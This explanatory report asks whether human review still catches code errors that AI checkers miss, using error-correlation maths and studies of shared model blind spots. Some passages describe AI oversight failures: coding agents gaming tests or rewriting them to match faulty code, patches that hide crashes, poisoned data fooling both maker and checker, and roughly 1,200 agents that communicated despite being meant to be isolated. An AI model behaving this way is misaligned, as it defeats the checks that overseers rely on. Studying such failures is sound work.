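# Whether human review still catches errors that AI checkers miss

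## What it means for a check to be independent

Human review of AI output means having a person check what an AI system has produced for errors, before or after anyone uses it. In some organisations, AI systems now produce much of the code, analysis and research, and other AI systems check that work faster than people can and with growing accuracy. People disagree about whether human reviewers still find errors that these checkers miss. Some think human reviewers are valuable because they miss different errors from AI. Others expect AI checkers to improve until people have nothing left to find. A third view is that independence between checks is what makes them valuable, and that it need not come from a person. The disagreement depends largely on what "independent" means, a term with an exact meaning that is easy to get wrong.

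At a software company, an AI system (the maker) might receive a request such as "let customers reset their password by text message" and write a code change, which is a set of edits to the existing program. An AI checker, which is either a different system or a second copy of the maker, then reads the change and reports anything that looks wrong. A person may also review the change before the company puts it into use. An error that passes every check is called an escape. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an analysis of AI in software security, describes pipelines in which one family of models writes the code, reviews it and also attacks it to find exploitable flaws.

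The relevant measure of human review is then the share of the AI checker's missed errors that a person catches. A reviewer who finds sixty errors in a month has added nothing by this measure if the AI checker had already flagged all sixty. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that steer coding agents. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person caught a concern that the AI had missed. This comes close to the measure, but it counts the cases in which a person added something, not the share of the AI's misses that people caught.

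There are other reasons to keep people in the pipeline. Under present governance rules, a named person or organisation answers for what a system does. Someone has to decide what the software is for, and someone has to be able to stop it. Reviewing also teaches people how the program works and maintains the skill they need when the machines fail. Ghanem puts most weight on responsibility, purpose and the power to stop the software, and points out that none of these requires a person to approve each change. These reasons would hold even if reviewers never caught an error that the AI had missed, so they cannot show whether reviewers catch such errors.

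A code change can meet its specification (the statement of what the output is supposed to do) and still be wrong, because the specification left out a case. Suppose the reviewer remarks that the company should never text a reset code to a phone number that someone changed yesterday. That remark counts as a catch only if the tally of errors includes errors in the specification, so two people could honestly measure the same reviewer and get different results. Leaving specification errors out removes the kind of flaw where Ghanem thinks people are hardest to replace. Counting them raises the AI checker's miss rate, perhaps by a lot.

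### The arithmetic of joint misses

A checker's miss rate is the share of real errors that it fails to flag. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest of the US defence research agency DARPA, the rules forbade human help and the finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, Ghanem reports. As a group they had a miss rate of 14%. (A checker that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the figure means little without a false-alarm rate beside it. Escapes, however, depend only on what happens to flawed outputs.)

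This report's question is about the conditional catch rate, which is the share of the AI checker's misses that the person then catches. A reviewer who finds 60% of all errors should be expected to find 60% of the ones the AI missed only if those are no harder for the reviewer than other errors.

Error correlation measures how far this fails. For each flawed output, write 1 if the AI checker missed it and 0 if it caught it, and do the same for the person. The error correlation, r, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns. It is 1 if they miss exactly the same items and 0 if a miss by one carries no information about the other, which is what independence means here. With p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates, the share of flaws that both miss is

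p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1−p₁)) · √(p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two language models that judge the same false claims. The formula holds for any pair of checkers, human or not, because it follows from the definition of correlation. The product p₁p₂ is the share of flaws that both checkers would miss if their errors were unrelated. The term after the plus sign is the additional share that both miss because their errors are correlated. Each square root is the standard deviation of one checker's column of ones and zeros, and multiplying r by both square roots converts it from a pure number into a share of the flaws.

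Suppose the maker produces 1,000 flawed outputs and the AI checker misses 5% of them, so 50 get through. The company can add either a second AI checker that also misses 5% of flawed outputs or a human reviewer who misses 40%.

| Added reviewer | Miss rate | Error correlation with the AI checker | Escapes out of 1,000 | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI checker | 5% | 0 | 2.5 | 95% |
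| Second AI checker | 5% | 0.4 | about 22 | 57% |
| Person | 40% | 0 | 20 | 60% |
| Person | 40% | 0.2 | about 41 | 17% |

The person misses eight times as many errors as the second AI checker. Yet if the person's misses are uncorrelated with the first checker's, slightly fewer errors get past both checks than with a second AI checker correlated at 0.4. So a weak reviewer can match a strong one if its misses overlap less with the first checker's. This depends on the correlation staying close to zero. At 0.2, twice as many errors get past both checks, and the person catches only about 9 of the errors the first checker missed, down from 30.

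When two checkers have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses (r) cannot reach 1, because the weaker checker must miss some errors that the stronger one catches. Gorbett and colleagues give the maximum, which is about 0.28 if the AI misses 5% of errors and the person misses 40%. At that correlation, the person misses everything the AI missed and contributes nothing. A correlation of 0.2 is about 70% of that maximum, whereas 0.4 between two equally good checkers is 40% of their maximum of 1. The difference comes from the miss rates, not from people being more sensitive to correlation than machines. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and AI models judging the same images and 0.66 to 0.84 between the models. Because the maximums may differ too, the gap between those figures may overstate the gap in how much a person and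 a second model each add.

The ceiling also falls as the AI checker improves. If the AI checker misses only 1% of flaws, 10 get through. A person with the same 40% miss rate would catch 6 of them if the two checks were independent, but only about 1 if their misses had a correlation of 0.1.

Low correlation is not a goal in itself. Gorbett and colleagues stress that a more diverse checker may also be a worse one, and that an increase in p₁p₂ can then offset the reduction in the correlation term. A person who misses 90% of errors entirely at random is perfectly independent but still misses 45 of the 50.

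### Why checkers fail together without copying each other

Two checkers' errors can be highly correlated even if the checkers have no contact with each other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why this happens with programs that separate teams write to the same specification. A critical system such as flight control can run several of these programs at once and take the majority's answer. Engineers had hoped that the programs would fail independently, as hardware components more or less do.

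In the Eckhardt-Lee model, every input has a difficulty, meaning the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any given input, but not over the whole run of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random and both coins are tossed, each shows tails half the time. Independence would then give two tails 25% of the time, but they actually come up 26% of the time. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing tails on one is slight evidence that the condition favours tails. In the same way, seeing one program fail is evidence that the input was hard, and so that the other program will fail too.

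In general, the probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The effect can be much larger than in the coin example. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up case with five possible inputs. One is very common, and every program handles it correctly; the other four are rare and troublesome. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the model they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

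The same mechanism can produce all of the 0.4 correlation between the two AI checkers in the 1,000-flaw example. Suppose 114 of the flaws are hard and the rest are easy. Each checker catches every easy flaw and has a 44% chance of missing each hard one, independently of the other checker. Each then misses about 50 flaws, including about 22 that both miss. The correlation would arise even if the checkers came from rival companies and never saw each other's output.

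If difficulty were the same for every kind of checker, a human reviewer would be no more independent than a second AI. Human review could add more under an extension by Littlewood and Miller, which gives each method its own difficulty for each item. The benefit then depends on how much the two methods' hard items overlap. If the items that are hard for one method are easy for the other, their failures are negatively correlated and the pair does better than independence would predict.

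Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended this from writing programs to checking them and applied it to experimental data. Computer science students looked for sixteen faults that experimenters had planted in two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and thirty-six ran tests. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another got past 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. On average, readers missed 43% of the faults and testers 48%, so reading was the better method. From the miss rates for each fault, the model predicts that two readers in succession would miss 24.4% of the faults, while one reader and one tester would miss 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent. With only sixteen faults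 and a group of students, the evidence for any particular number is thin, and the results for pairs are calculated because no pair actually worked through the programs in turn. But they show how adding a worse checker can catch more faults than repeating a better one. In one of the two programs, faults that were harder for readers also tended slightly to be harder for testers, and the mixed pair was still predicted to do better.

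Those checkers were all human. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to a specialist who reads breast X-rays using software that marks suspicious features. They focus on the probability that the human fails given that the machine has failed, which is one minus the conditional catch rate. In their illustrative numbers, chosen to be realistic in scale, the software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. The specialist catches 82% of the easy cancers that the software misses, but only 10% of the difficult ones.

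If one cancer in five is difficult, as in their imagined trial, the difficult cases make up 59% of the software's misses, and the specialist's conditional catch rate is 39%. If only one in ten is difficult, as in their imagined clinic, the rate rises to 54%, even though the specialist and the software are the same. A conditional catch rate therefore depends on the mix of work as well as on the reviewer and the checker, so a company that moves its reviewers to harder code should expect their rate to change even if nobody's skill does.

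Eckhardt and Lee doubted, for a related reason, that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together. The same doubt applies to r in the joint-miss formula. The formula is exact for whatever collection of flaws r comes from, but r is an average over that collection. A person may be close to independent of the AI checker on misread requirements while sharing nearly all its misses on, say, subtle timing faults.

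### The maker's own flaws

A checker can share failures with the maker as well as with other checkers. Ghanem gives a reason to expect this when the maker and checker are both AI systems with a common "substrate", meaning the training data, model lineage, training method and tools that shape a system's errors. A model tends to write code that it treats as normal. If it treats a flawed pattern as normal, it will produce that pattern often, and a checker built on the same model will not flag it as unusual.

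The coincident-failure ratio measures how independent a check is. It is the checker's miss rate on the maker's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently of the maker. A ratio of 1 means the checker misses both kinds equally often. Above 1, it misses the maker's flaws more often than the planted ones, and below 1 it misses them less often. The same checker can have a ratio of 1 with one maker and 3 with another. The ratio also applies to human reviewers, and Ghanem expects a person's ratio to rise if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own view. Ghanem's article presents these ideas as hypotheses and explains how to test them, but reports no new experiment.

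Suppose a company tests its AI checker on planted flaws and it misses 5% of them. If the checker's coincident-failure ratio with its own maker is 3, then 150 of the maker's 1,000 flaws get through, instead of the 50 the company would expect from the test. An independent human reviewer who misses 40% of flaws would catch 90 of those 150 and leave 60. So a high ratio means the AI checker performs worse in use than in testing and leaves more flaws for a human reviewer to find, provided the reviewer doesn't share its blind spots.

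The ratio is reliable only if the planted flaws are as hard to spot as the ones the maker produces. If they are cruder, any competent checker will do better on them, and the ratio will come out above 1 even for a checker that shares no blind spots with the maker. A difference in difficulty can therefore be mistaken for shared blind spots, as it can when comparing two checkers. Ghanem recommends reporting the ratio separately for each class of flaw and repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. This is sensible, but someone still has to judge whether the planted flaws within each class are as hard to see as the real ones.

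## The case that human reviewers catch what AI systems miss together

One argument for human review concedes that AI checkers are faster than people and, on average, more accurate. It holds that a person is still worth having because of which errors that person misses, whatever the total. The argument has four steps:

1. The maker and the AI checker learned from much the same data by much the same methods, and they often descend from the same earlier models.
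2. A flaw that a model tends to produce is therefore one that it and its relatives tend to overlook, so the errors left after AI checking pile up in their common blind spots.
3. People learned from other material and for other purposes, so their blind spots lie elsewhere.
4. Even a reviewer who misses more errors overall will therefore catch some of the ones that remain.

A weaker judge can correct a stronger one, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found something similar among language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They had small models label examples from which larger models then learned. The small models averaged about 79% accuracy, while the larger ones could reach about 86% by learning from correct answers. Goel and colleagues estimated that the larger models could reach at most about 89% if they could also use everything that only the small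 models got right. On those figures, the small models had the answer to about a fifth of the questions that the larger ones would still miss. The larger models also gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the small models' mistakes.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that committees of three people were slightly less accurate than an AI model (62.5% against 65.3%). However, on 12.7% of all items, the committees were right and the model was wrong.

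### What the maker and the checker have in common

In an experiment, Zietsman (2026) had four AI coding tools review a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel. A planted bug swapped the 30 minutes required for jets with the 45 required for piston aircraft. In all five of its runs, Anthropic's Claude gave the swapped figures as the correct rule and passed the code. A model that makes this mistake would presumably introduce the same bug if asked to write the function, though Zietsman did not test this.

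Ghanem divides the substrate into six dimensions, and a maker and checker can overlap more or less on each. The vendor column in the table below follows Ghanem's scheme, and the last column extends it to a human reviewer.

| Dimension | What the maker and checker may share | Does switching to another vendor's model change it? | Does a human reviewer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public code, documentation, vulnerability databases | Usually not | Partly |
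| Lineage | Base model, "teacher" model, architecture | Partly | Yes |
| Training method and vendor | Feedback data, safety training, test suites | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and context | Prompts, retrieved documents, scanners | No | Only if the reviewer looks beyond them |
| Method of checking | Learned judgement, fixed rules or formal proof | No | Partly, since human judgement is also learned |
| Standard of comparison | The model's expectation, the specification or the actual need | No | Only if the reviewer knows the need |

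Models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same coding errors from every model. The training data of every model may also lack a fact needed to catch an error. Another of Zietsman's functions broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis. All four tools missed the error in all five runs.

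Tools from different companies can run on related models. One of the four tools, Amazon Q, ran on a version of Claude, so a company that had Claude write its code and Amazon Q review it would still be relying on one family of models. In Zietsman's test, the two tools differed only because Amazon Q missed more. It caught nothing that Claude had missed in every run.

Training methods affect which outputs an AI checker favors, as well as what it knows. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Using a separate agent as the judge helped, but did not immediately remove the leniency.

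Tools and context determine what information a checker has. If the model doing the work and the model checking it consult the same outdated manual, they can make the same mistake no matter how different the models are. Zietsman had to rerun Google's Gemini because its command-line tool had opened the experiment's specification files before answering, which gave it information that the other checkers lacked.

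A second language model also checks in the same way as the first, by learned judgement. A memory sanitiser, which detects illegal memory access while a program runs, uses fixed rules rather than learned expectations of what code normally looks like.

The last dimension is the standard the checker compares the output against. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI agents the specification of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification was ambiguous about how to compute an angle. The two readings agree in exact arithmetic but can differ under the program's rounding tolerance, and some programs from a Gemini model failed for this reason. A checker that has only the same specification has no basis for choosing between the readings.

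Ghanem concludes that changing vendor alters the training method and part of the lineage but leaves the rest largely unchanged. The most common mistake in the experiment by Ron and colleagues is consistent with this. The program had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions tested the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can hold them when the triangle has an obtuse angle. The error appeared in agents from several vendors and in all three programming languages. Similarly, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes similar forecasting errors in three companies' models partly to overlapping web data, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found highly correlated errors among the more accurate models, even across vendors.

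Changing vendor can still help. Gemini caught the swapped fuel reserves in every run, while Claude, Amazon Q and OpenAI's Codex always missed them, but a buyer could not have predicted this from the vendors' names.

### Manipulation and coordination

Accidental errors get past two checkers only some of the time, but an attacker can design errors to get past both. Ghanem reviews research in which a few crafted files in a code-writing model's training data steered it towards insecure suggestions, and other work showing that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost. If the model that writes the code and the model that checks it both learned from the poisoned data, the first may write the insecure pattern and the second may accept it as normal. Inputs designed to fool one model while it is in use can also fool others with a similar structure.

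The correlation between two AI checkers' errors on ordinary flaws doesn't show whether both would miss a pattern designed to get past them. The correlation might be 0.2 on last year's bugs, and both checkers could still miss every instance of such a pattern.

Human reviewers have not trained on the poisoned dataset. Ghanem also cites evidence that small alterations that reliably fool trained classifiers affect human observers only under severe time limits, and even then much less. That evidence is about perception rather than code review, and a plausible comment or a trusted colleague's name on a change can mislead a person too. But the argument holds as long as the same trick seldom works on both the person and the machine.

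Running more AI agents does not necessarily provide more independent judgements. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents were meant to be isolated from one another. Instead, they communicated and worked on joint projects while sharing a mistaken belief about how the evaluation would score them.

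Even without any contact, correlated agents add less than their number suggests. Suppose n equally accurate agents vote, and every pair has error correlation r. Averaging their votes then removes only as much random error as averaging the votes of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. At a correlation of 0.4, 1,000 agents are worth about 2.5 independent ones, and adding more never takes the figure above 2.5.

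### Knowledge that is not in the artefact

People may also catch errors because they know something that neither AI system was given. Zietsman's main complaint about AI review is that the maker and the checker both work from the same artefact. A checker that has only the code can judge whether it is consistent and conventional, but has to guess what someone wanted it to do.

In Zietsman's tests, Claude's catch rate depended on how much the code itself revealed about the bug. Claude caught five textbook bugs in every run. For five bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, its catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%. It never caught the bug in a function that estimates interest rates between two known points. The function interpolated linearly, but the bond-market convention is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale. In all five runs, Claude flagged a possible problem with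 the order of the data and marked the calculation correct.

These experiments are small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis. No human reviewers took part, so the results show what AI checkers can miss but not whether a person would have caught the same bugs. A medical coding specialist would probably know the rule about external causes, but most programmers would not. On this argument, it is important to choose a reviewer who knows the field.

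Scientific peer review provides related evidence. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The best AI reviewer scored higher than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but the AI reviewers had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, including a limited grasp of the methods accepted in particular subfields.

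Some of this human advantage would disappear if people wrote down what they know. In Zietsman's first attempt at the experiment on field conventions, descriptions inside the code stated the conventions, and Zietsman removed them because they served as a specification. But organisations have unpublished policies, and some relevant facts are too recent or too local for anyone to have recorded. The reviewer who objects to texting a reset code to a number changed yesterday may be remembering last month's fraud case. People also have the authority to decide what an unclear requirement should mean, which is a separate reason to involve them.

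### People have common blind spots too

People study the same textbooks and copy one another's habits. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the interceptor program, an experiment that Ron and colleagues later repeated with AI agents. The human programmers' versions also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This seems to count against human review as much as against AI review.

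Ghanem replies that the argument depends on how closely a person's errors correlate with the machine's, not with another person's. If ten human reviewers all miss exactly the same errors, there is no reason to hire more than one, but that one may still catch many of the errors the AI checker misses. People may also be less alike than AI systems in some kinds of review. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

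The objection is more serious if people miss the same errors as the models, and there are reasons to think they do. Models learned largely from text and code that people wrote, and Ghanem notes that they reproduce the insecure habits in that material. Both a model and a human reviewer may treat a mistake as normal if programmers have made it for decades. Some problems are also hard for anyone. The failures of the 1986 programs clustered in the geometry, where most of the AI agents' failures also occurred forty years later.

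The weakest step in the argument is therefore the claim that people learned from different material than the models did. People do have experience that is not in the training data, such as running the system and dealing with its users, but no one can work out from first principles how much that experience makes their errors differ from a model's.

### Which steps are empirical

The first three steps are claims about particular systems and people. The last is arithmetic, and it holds only if the person's misses do not overlap too much with the AI checker's. Ghanem says the claim that a common substrate produces common misses would be weakened if a maker and checker with the same substrate had a coincident-failure ratio indistinguishable from 1 across classes of flaw. The claim that vendor names are a poor guide to independence would fail if vendor identity explained most of the variation in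 that ratio.

How much human reviewers contribute is also an empirical question. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) finds that a person and a machine whose answers are combined according to their confidence can do better together than either does alone only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. That threshold falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also derives conditions on how the errors must relate, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on forecasting tasks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

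Both papers are about merging two answers into one, where a person's wrong answer can replace a correct one from the machine. In review, a person's mistakes do less harm if someone investigates each flag before acting on it. A person who catches even a few of the errors the AI checker missed then reduces the number that get through, though reviewing and ruling out false alarms takes time.

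## The case that better AI checkers make human review redundant

Some developers argue that human review is no longer worth the time it takes, because AI checkers keep improving and will soon miss so few errors that a person will have almost nothing left to find. Some of these developers have already stopped reading code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to a firm's computer systems. The team calls its method a "software factory" and forbids people to write or review the code. Larger companies, including Anthropic, have also reduced human review, but StrongDM's rules are the starkest example of this position.

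### Shipping code that nobody has read

McCarthy traces the idea to an update of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in October 2024. Before the update, an AI agent working on a program for a long time accumulated mistakes until the program became unusable. Afterwards, long runs tended to make the program more correct. If each round of work removes more errors than it adds, a team can improve its program by paying for more rounds. McCarthy's rule of thumb is to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI use for each engineer.

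The team first relied on ordinary automated tests, but the agents took shortcuts. If a test expects the answer "true", a function that always returns "true" will pass it. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code, because the tests were stored alongside the code.

StrongDM's team wrote scenarios, each describing something a user would do from start to finish, and hid them from the coding agents. For the password-reset feature, a scenario might follow a customer who changed their phone number yesterday and now asks for a code. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this to hiring an outside team to attack the product. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents work until the hidden scenarios pass and continue to pass.

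Much of the team's software contains language models, so it can behave differently from one run to the next, and one pass or fail is weak evidence of how well it works. The team instead measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model judges the runs, so if it approved 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%.

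Running scenarios on this scale against real services would be slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. StrongDM's team therefore built working copies of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta, and runs thousands of scenarios an hour against them. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team builds each copy from the service's published interface and known edge cases, then compares it with the real service until it finds no more differences.

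This system doesn't require anyone to understand the code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares code to the weights of a trained model, which people judge by the model's behavior rather than by reading the numbers. But McCarthy gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, Willison also pointed out that StrongDM's AI lab used this method but the company wasn't yet building its core product with it.

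Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, makes the case as a working developer who reviewed code by hand for years. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed code change.) Martin concedes that "It isn't safe to stop reading code" and that some bugs will reach users, but argues that no number of human reviews ever guaranteed a bug-free release. In Martin's view, teams always had to decide how many rounds of review were worth paying for, and AI has made each round very cheap. Martin also remembers most human review as arguments about style, with some excellent bug-catching mixed in.

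Martin has replaced reading code with AI reviewers built on different models and automatic rules that block common AI mistakes. One reviewer might see only the change, another the whole program and a third only the specification. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program by hand. Trying out the program is a form of human review, because a person is checking the output for errors.

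### How accuracy limits what a person can add

The case for human review depends on people and AI missing different errors. The case against it can grant that they do. Every flaw that both checkers miss is a flaw that the AI checker missed, so the share that both miss can never exceed the AI checker's own miss rate:

share missed by both ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

If an AI checker misses 0.5% of 1,000 flaws, at most 5 get through, with or without human review, even if all 5 lie in a blind spot that every AI model shares.

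A more accurate AI checker can therefore replace an independent reviewer. If an AI checker misses 5% of flaws and an independent reviewer catches 60% of those, 20 flaws out of 1,000 get through. The same number get through with an AI checker that misses 2% and no reviewer.

One commenter in the Hacker News discussion compares AI checkers to self-driving cars, which need to be better than people but not perfect. That would be enough reason to choose an AI checker over a human reviewer, but a company can use both, and we can't tell how much the reviewer would add just from knowing that the checker is better.

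The bound also applies to the share of flaws missed, not the number. Martin mentions claims that AI makes development 20 to 100 times faster. If a company produced 20 times as many changes with the same proportion of flaws, a checker with a tenth of the old miss rate would still miss twice as many flaws.

### The cost of each catch

Suppose a company makes 20,000 code changes, of which 1,000 are flawed. The AI checker raises no false alarms, and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each change it passes. The person's misses are independent of the AI's, so the person catches 60% of the flaws the AI misses.

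| AI miss rate | Flaws the AI passes | Flaws the person catches | Hours of review | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | about 4,760 | about 160 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | about 4,760 | about 400 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | about 4,750 | about 1,580 |

As the AI checker improves, human review takes almost as many hours, because reviewers spend nearly all of their time on sound code. The number of errors they catch falls in proportion to the AI's miss rate. At $100 an hour, each extra error caught costs about $16,000 when the AI misses 5% and about $158,000 when it misses 0.5%. Better-written code has the same effect as a better checker, since it leaves fewer flaws to find.

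This assumes that the person's catch rate stays at 60%, which may be generous. A reviewer who works eight hours a day would read 32 changes. If the AI misses 5% of flaws, the reviewer would see a flawed change about once every 12 working days. If it misses 0.5%, that becomes about once every 119 working days, or roughly twice a year. Pluralistic's *AI software assistants make the hardest kinds of bugs to spot* (2025) cites airport security as a warning. Screeners easily spot water bottles, which they see all day, but often miss the guns and bombs that testers smuggle through, because they almost never see a real one. Code review may not work the same way, but if rarity halved the reviewer's catch rate, each catch would take twice as much review time.

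Human review also delays changes. Even Horthy, who wants people to keep reviewing code, estimates in *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026) that agents write a change in minutes or hours, while human review and testing take hours or days. Ghanem expects companies to remove a human approval step when a machine can patch a flaw in seconds, because the step then only delays the fix.

Reviewers can also make things worse. Suppose the person wrongly "corrects" 1% of the 19,000 sound changes, and one in 20 of those corrections introduces a new flaw. That adds 9 or 10 flaws, so the review would still be worthwhile if it caught 30 flaws, but not if it caught 3. In some trials, people have lowered the quality of an AI's results. A software company can fairly easily address this by running the AI checker again on anything the reviewer changes. The argument is stronger where the person's decision is final.

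### What the AI Cyber Challenge found

The AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 DARPA contest that barred human help, is good evidence of how far machines can get alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each system managed its own computing budget and had to find the flaws, prove them and write patches to fix them.

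DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. The announcement describes 43 as 68% of the flaws found, but it is 68% of all the planted flaws and about 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* lists the models the teams used most, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which are now well behind the best.

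The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These may be the strongest evidence for the redundancy view, because they were in published code that people maintained. The maintainers independently found one of them at about the same time, but any human review of the code had missed the other 17.

Still, the contest can't show how much a human reviewer would have added, because no people searched the same code for comparison. The total of 54 combines the results of seven systems, and a company that ran only one would find fewer. Not all of that total was the work of AI, either. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, a result Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language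 models.

To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program visibly misbehave, such as by crashing. Sending a reset code to a phone number that changed yesterday would not cause a crash.

Human reviewers found more errors in a separate test, in which Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, try to repair the planted flaws. Automatic checks tested whether each patched program still built, no longer failed on the original input and passed its functional tests. Two people then reviewed the patches that had passed, and judged 20 of 53 wrong for one agent and 26 of 57 for the other. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, such as one that put a fixed limit on a loop that should never have run forever. Another stopped the crash but made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges.

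This manual review took two person-weeks, or less than two hours for each of the 46 wrong patches. The best case in the cost example was 160 hours for each wrong change. Review took far less time per error here because more than 40% of the patches that reached the reviewers were wrong, compared with about one change in 381 in that best case.

The result is directly relevant to StrongDM's approach, since these patches had passed checks on the program's behaviour before people examined them and found the mistakes. But the checks did not include an AI reviewer, and a current one might have caught many of the same mistakes. Better automatic checks also seemed to help in the contest. At least 79% of the patches from each of three teams were correct, and Zhang and colleagues associate higher accuracy with testing against several failing inputs, fuzzing the patched program or having a language model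 criticise the patch.

### Errors that the miss rate leaves out

A company can calculate a miss rate only on errors it knows about. Suppose its AI checker misses 5 of 1,000 known flaws, a miss rate of 0.5%. If the code also contains 50 flaws of a kind nobody thought to test for, and the checker misses them all, the true miss rate is about 5.2%. The bound on joint misses still holds, but the company has calculated it from the wrong miss rate. Human reviewers might also miss those 50 flaws.

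Hidden scenarios have the same weakness. They keep the coding agents from tailoring code to the tests, but they cover only the situations that someone thought to describe. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion objected that if a copied service behaves differently from the real one, the test results will be wrong too. StrongDM reduces this risk by comparing the copies with the live services, but the team stops when it finds no more differences, and some may remain. Martin accepts a version of this point and doesn't delegate the requirements, because several different models can agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

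Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds the satisfaction score circular because the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't fix blind spots that the coding agent and the judge share. The article doesn't measure how large those blind spots are.

Horthy, whose company HumanLayer tried working without reading code in July 2025, now recommends restoring human review because of a different kind of flaw. Every attempt by the agents to fix one problem failed, and an engineer had to investigate code that nobody had read for months while users waited. Horthy argues that developers train coding models to pass tests, and a patch can pass every test while making the program harder to change later. That difficulty may appear only months afterwards, so neither the training nor the tests penalise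 it.

Horthy admits that existing benchmarks can't prove this, and thinks future models may overcome it. Horthy also has a business interest. Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* notes that HumanLayer sells tools that help people collaborate on AI-assisted development. But the complaint is about hard-to-maintain code, which bug counts leave out. If a company treats such code as an error, its AI checker's miss rate could be much higher than the bug figures suggest.

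The count also gives every missed error equal weight, though an AI checker may catch nearly all the routine mistakes and still miss the one that exposes every customer's data. Willison was struck that StrongDM would try this, since security software is "the last thing you would expect" a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

### Worthless, or just too expensive

Human review could be redundant if people catch nothing that the AI misses, or if what they catch isn't worth the cost. Better AI checkers don't show that people catch nothing. In the cost example, the person catches 60% of the AI's misses whether the AI misses 5% of flaws or 0.5%. Showing that people catch nothing would take evidence about human reviewers, which neither McCarthy nor Martin offers.

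Dropping routine review can be justified if the damage people would prevent costs less than their time. At $100 an hour and a 0.5% miss rate, reviewing every change pays only if the average flaw caught would have done more than $158,000 of damage. Flaws in much ordinary software would do less damage than that. The 4,750 hours of review also amount to more than two years of an engineer's work, and the engineer might prevent more errors by spending that time writing scenarios or clarifying requirements.

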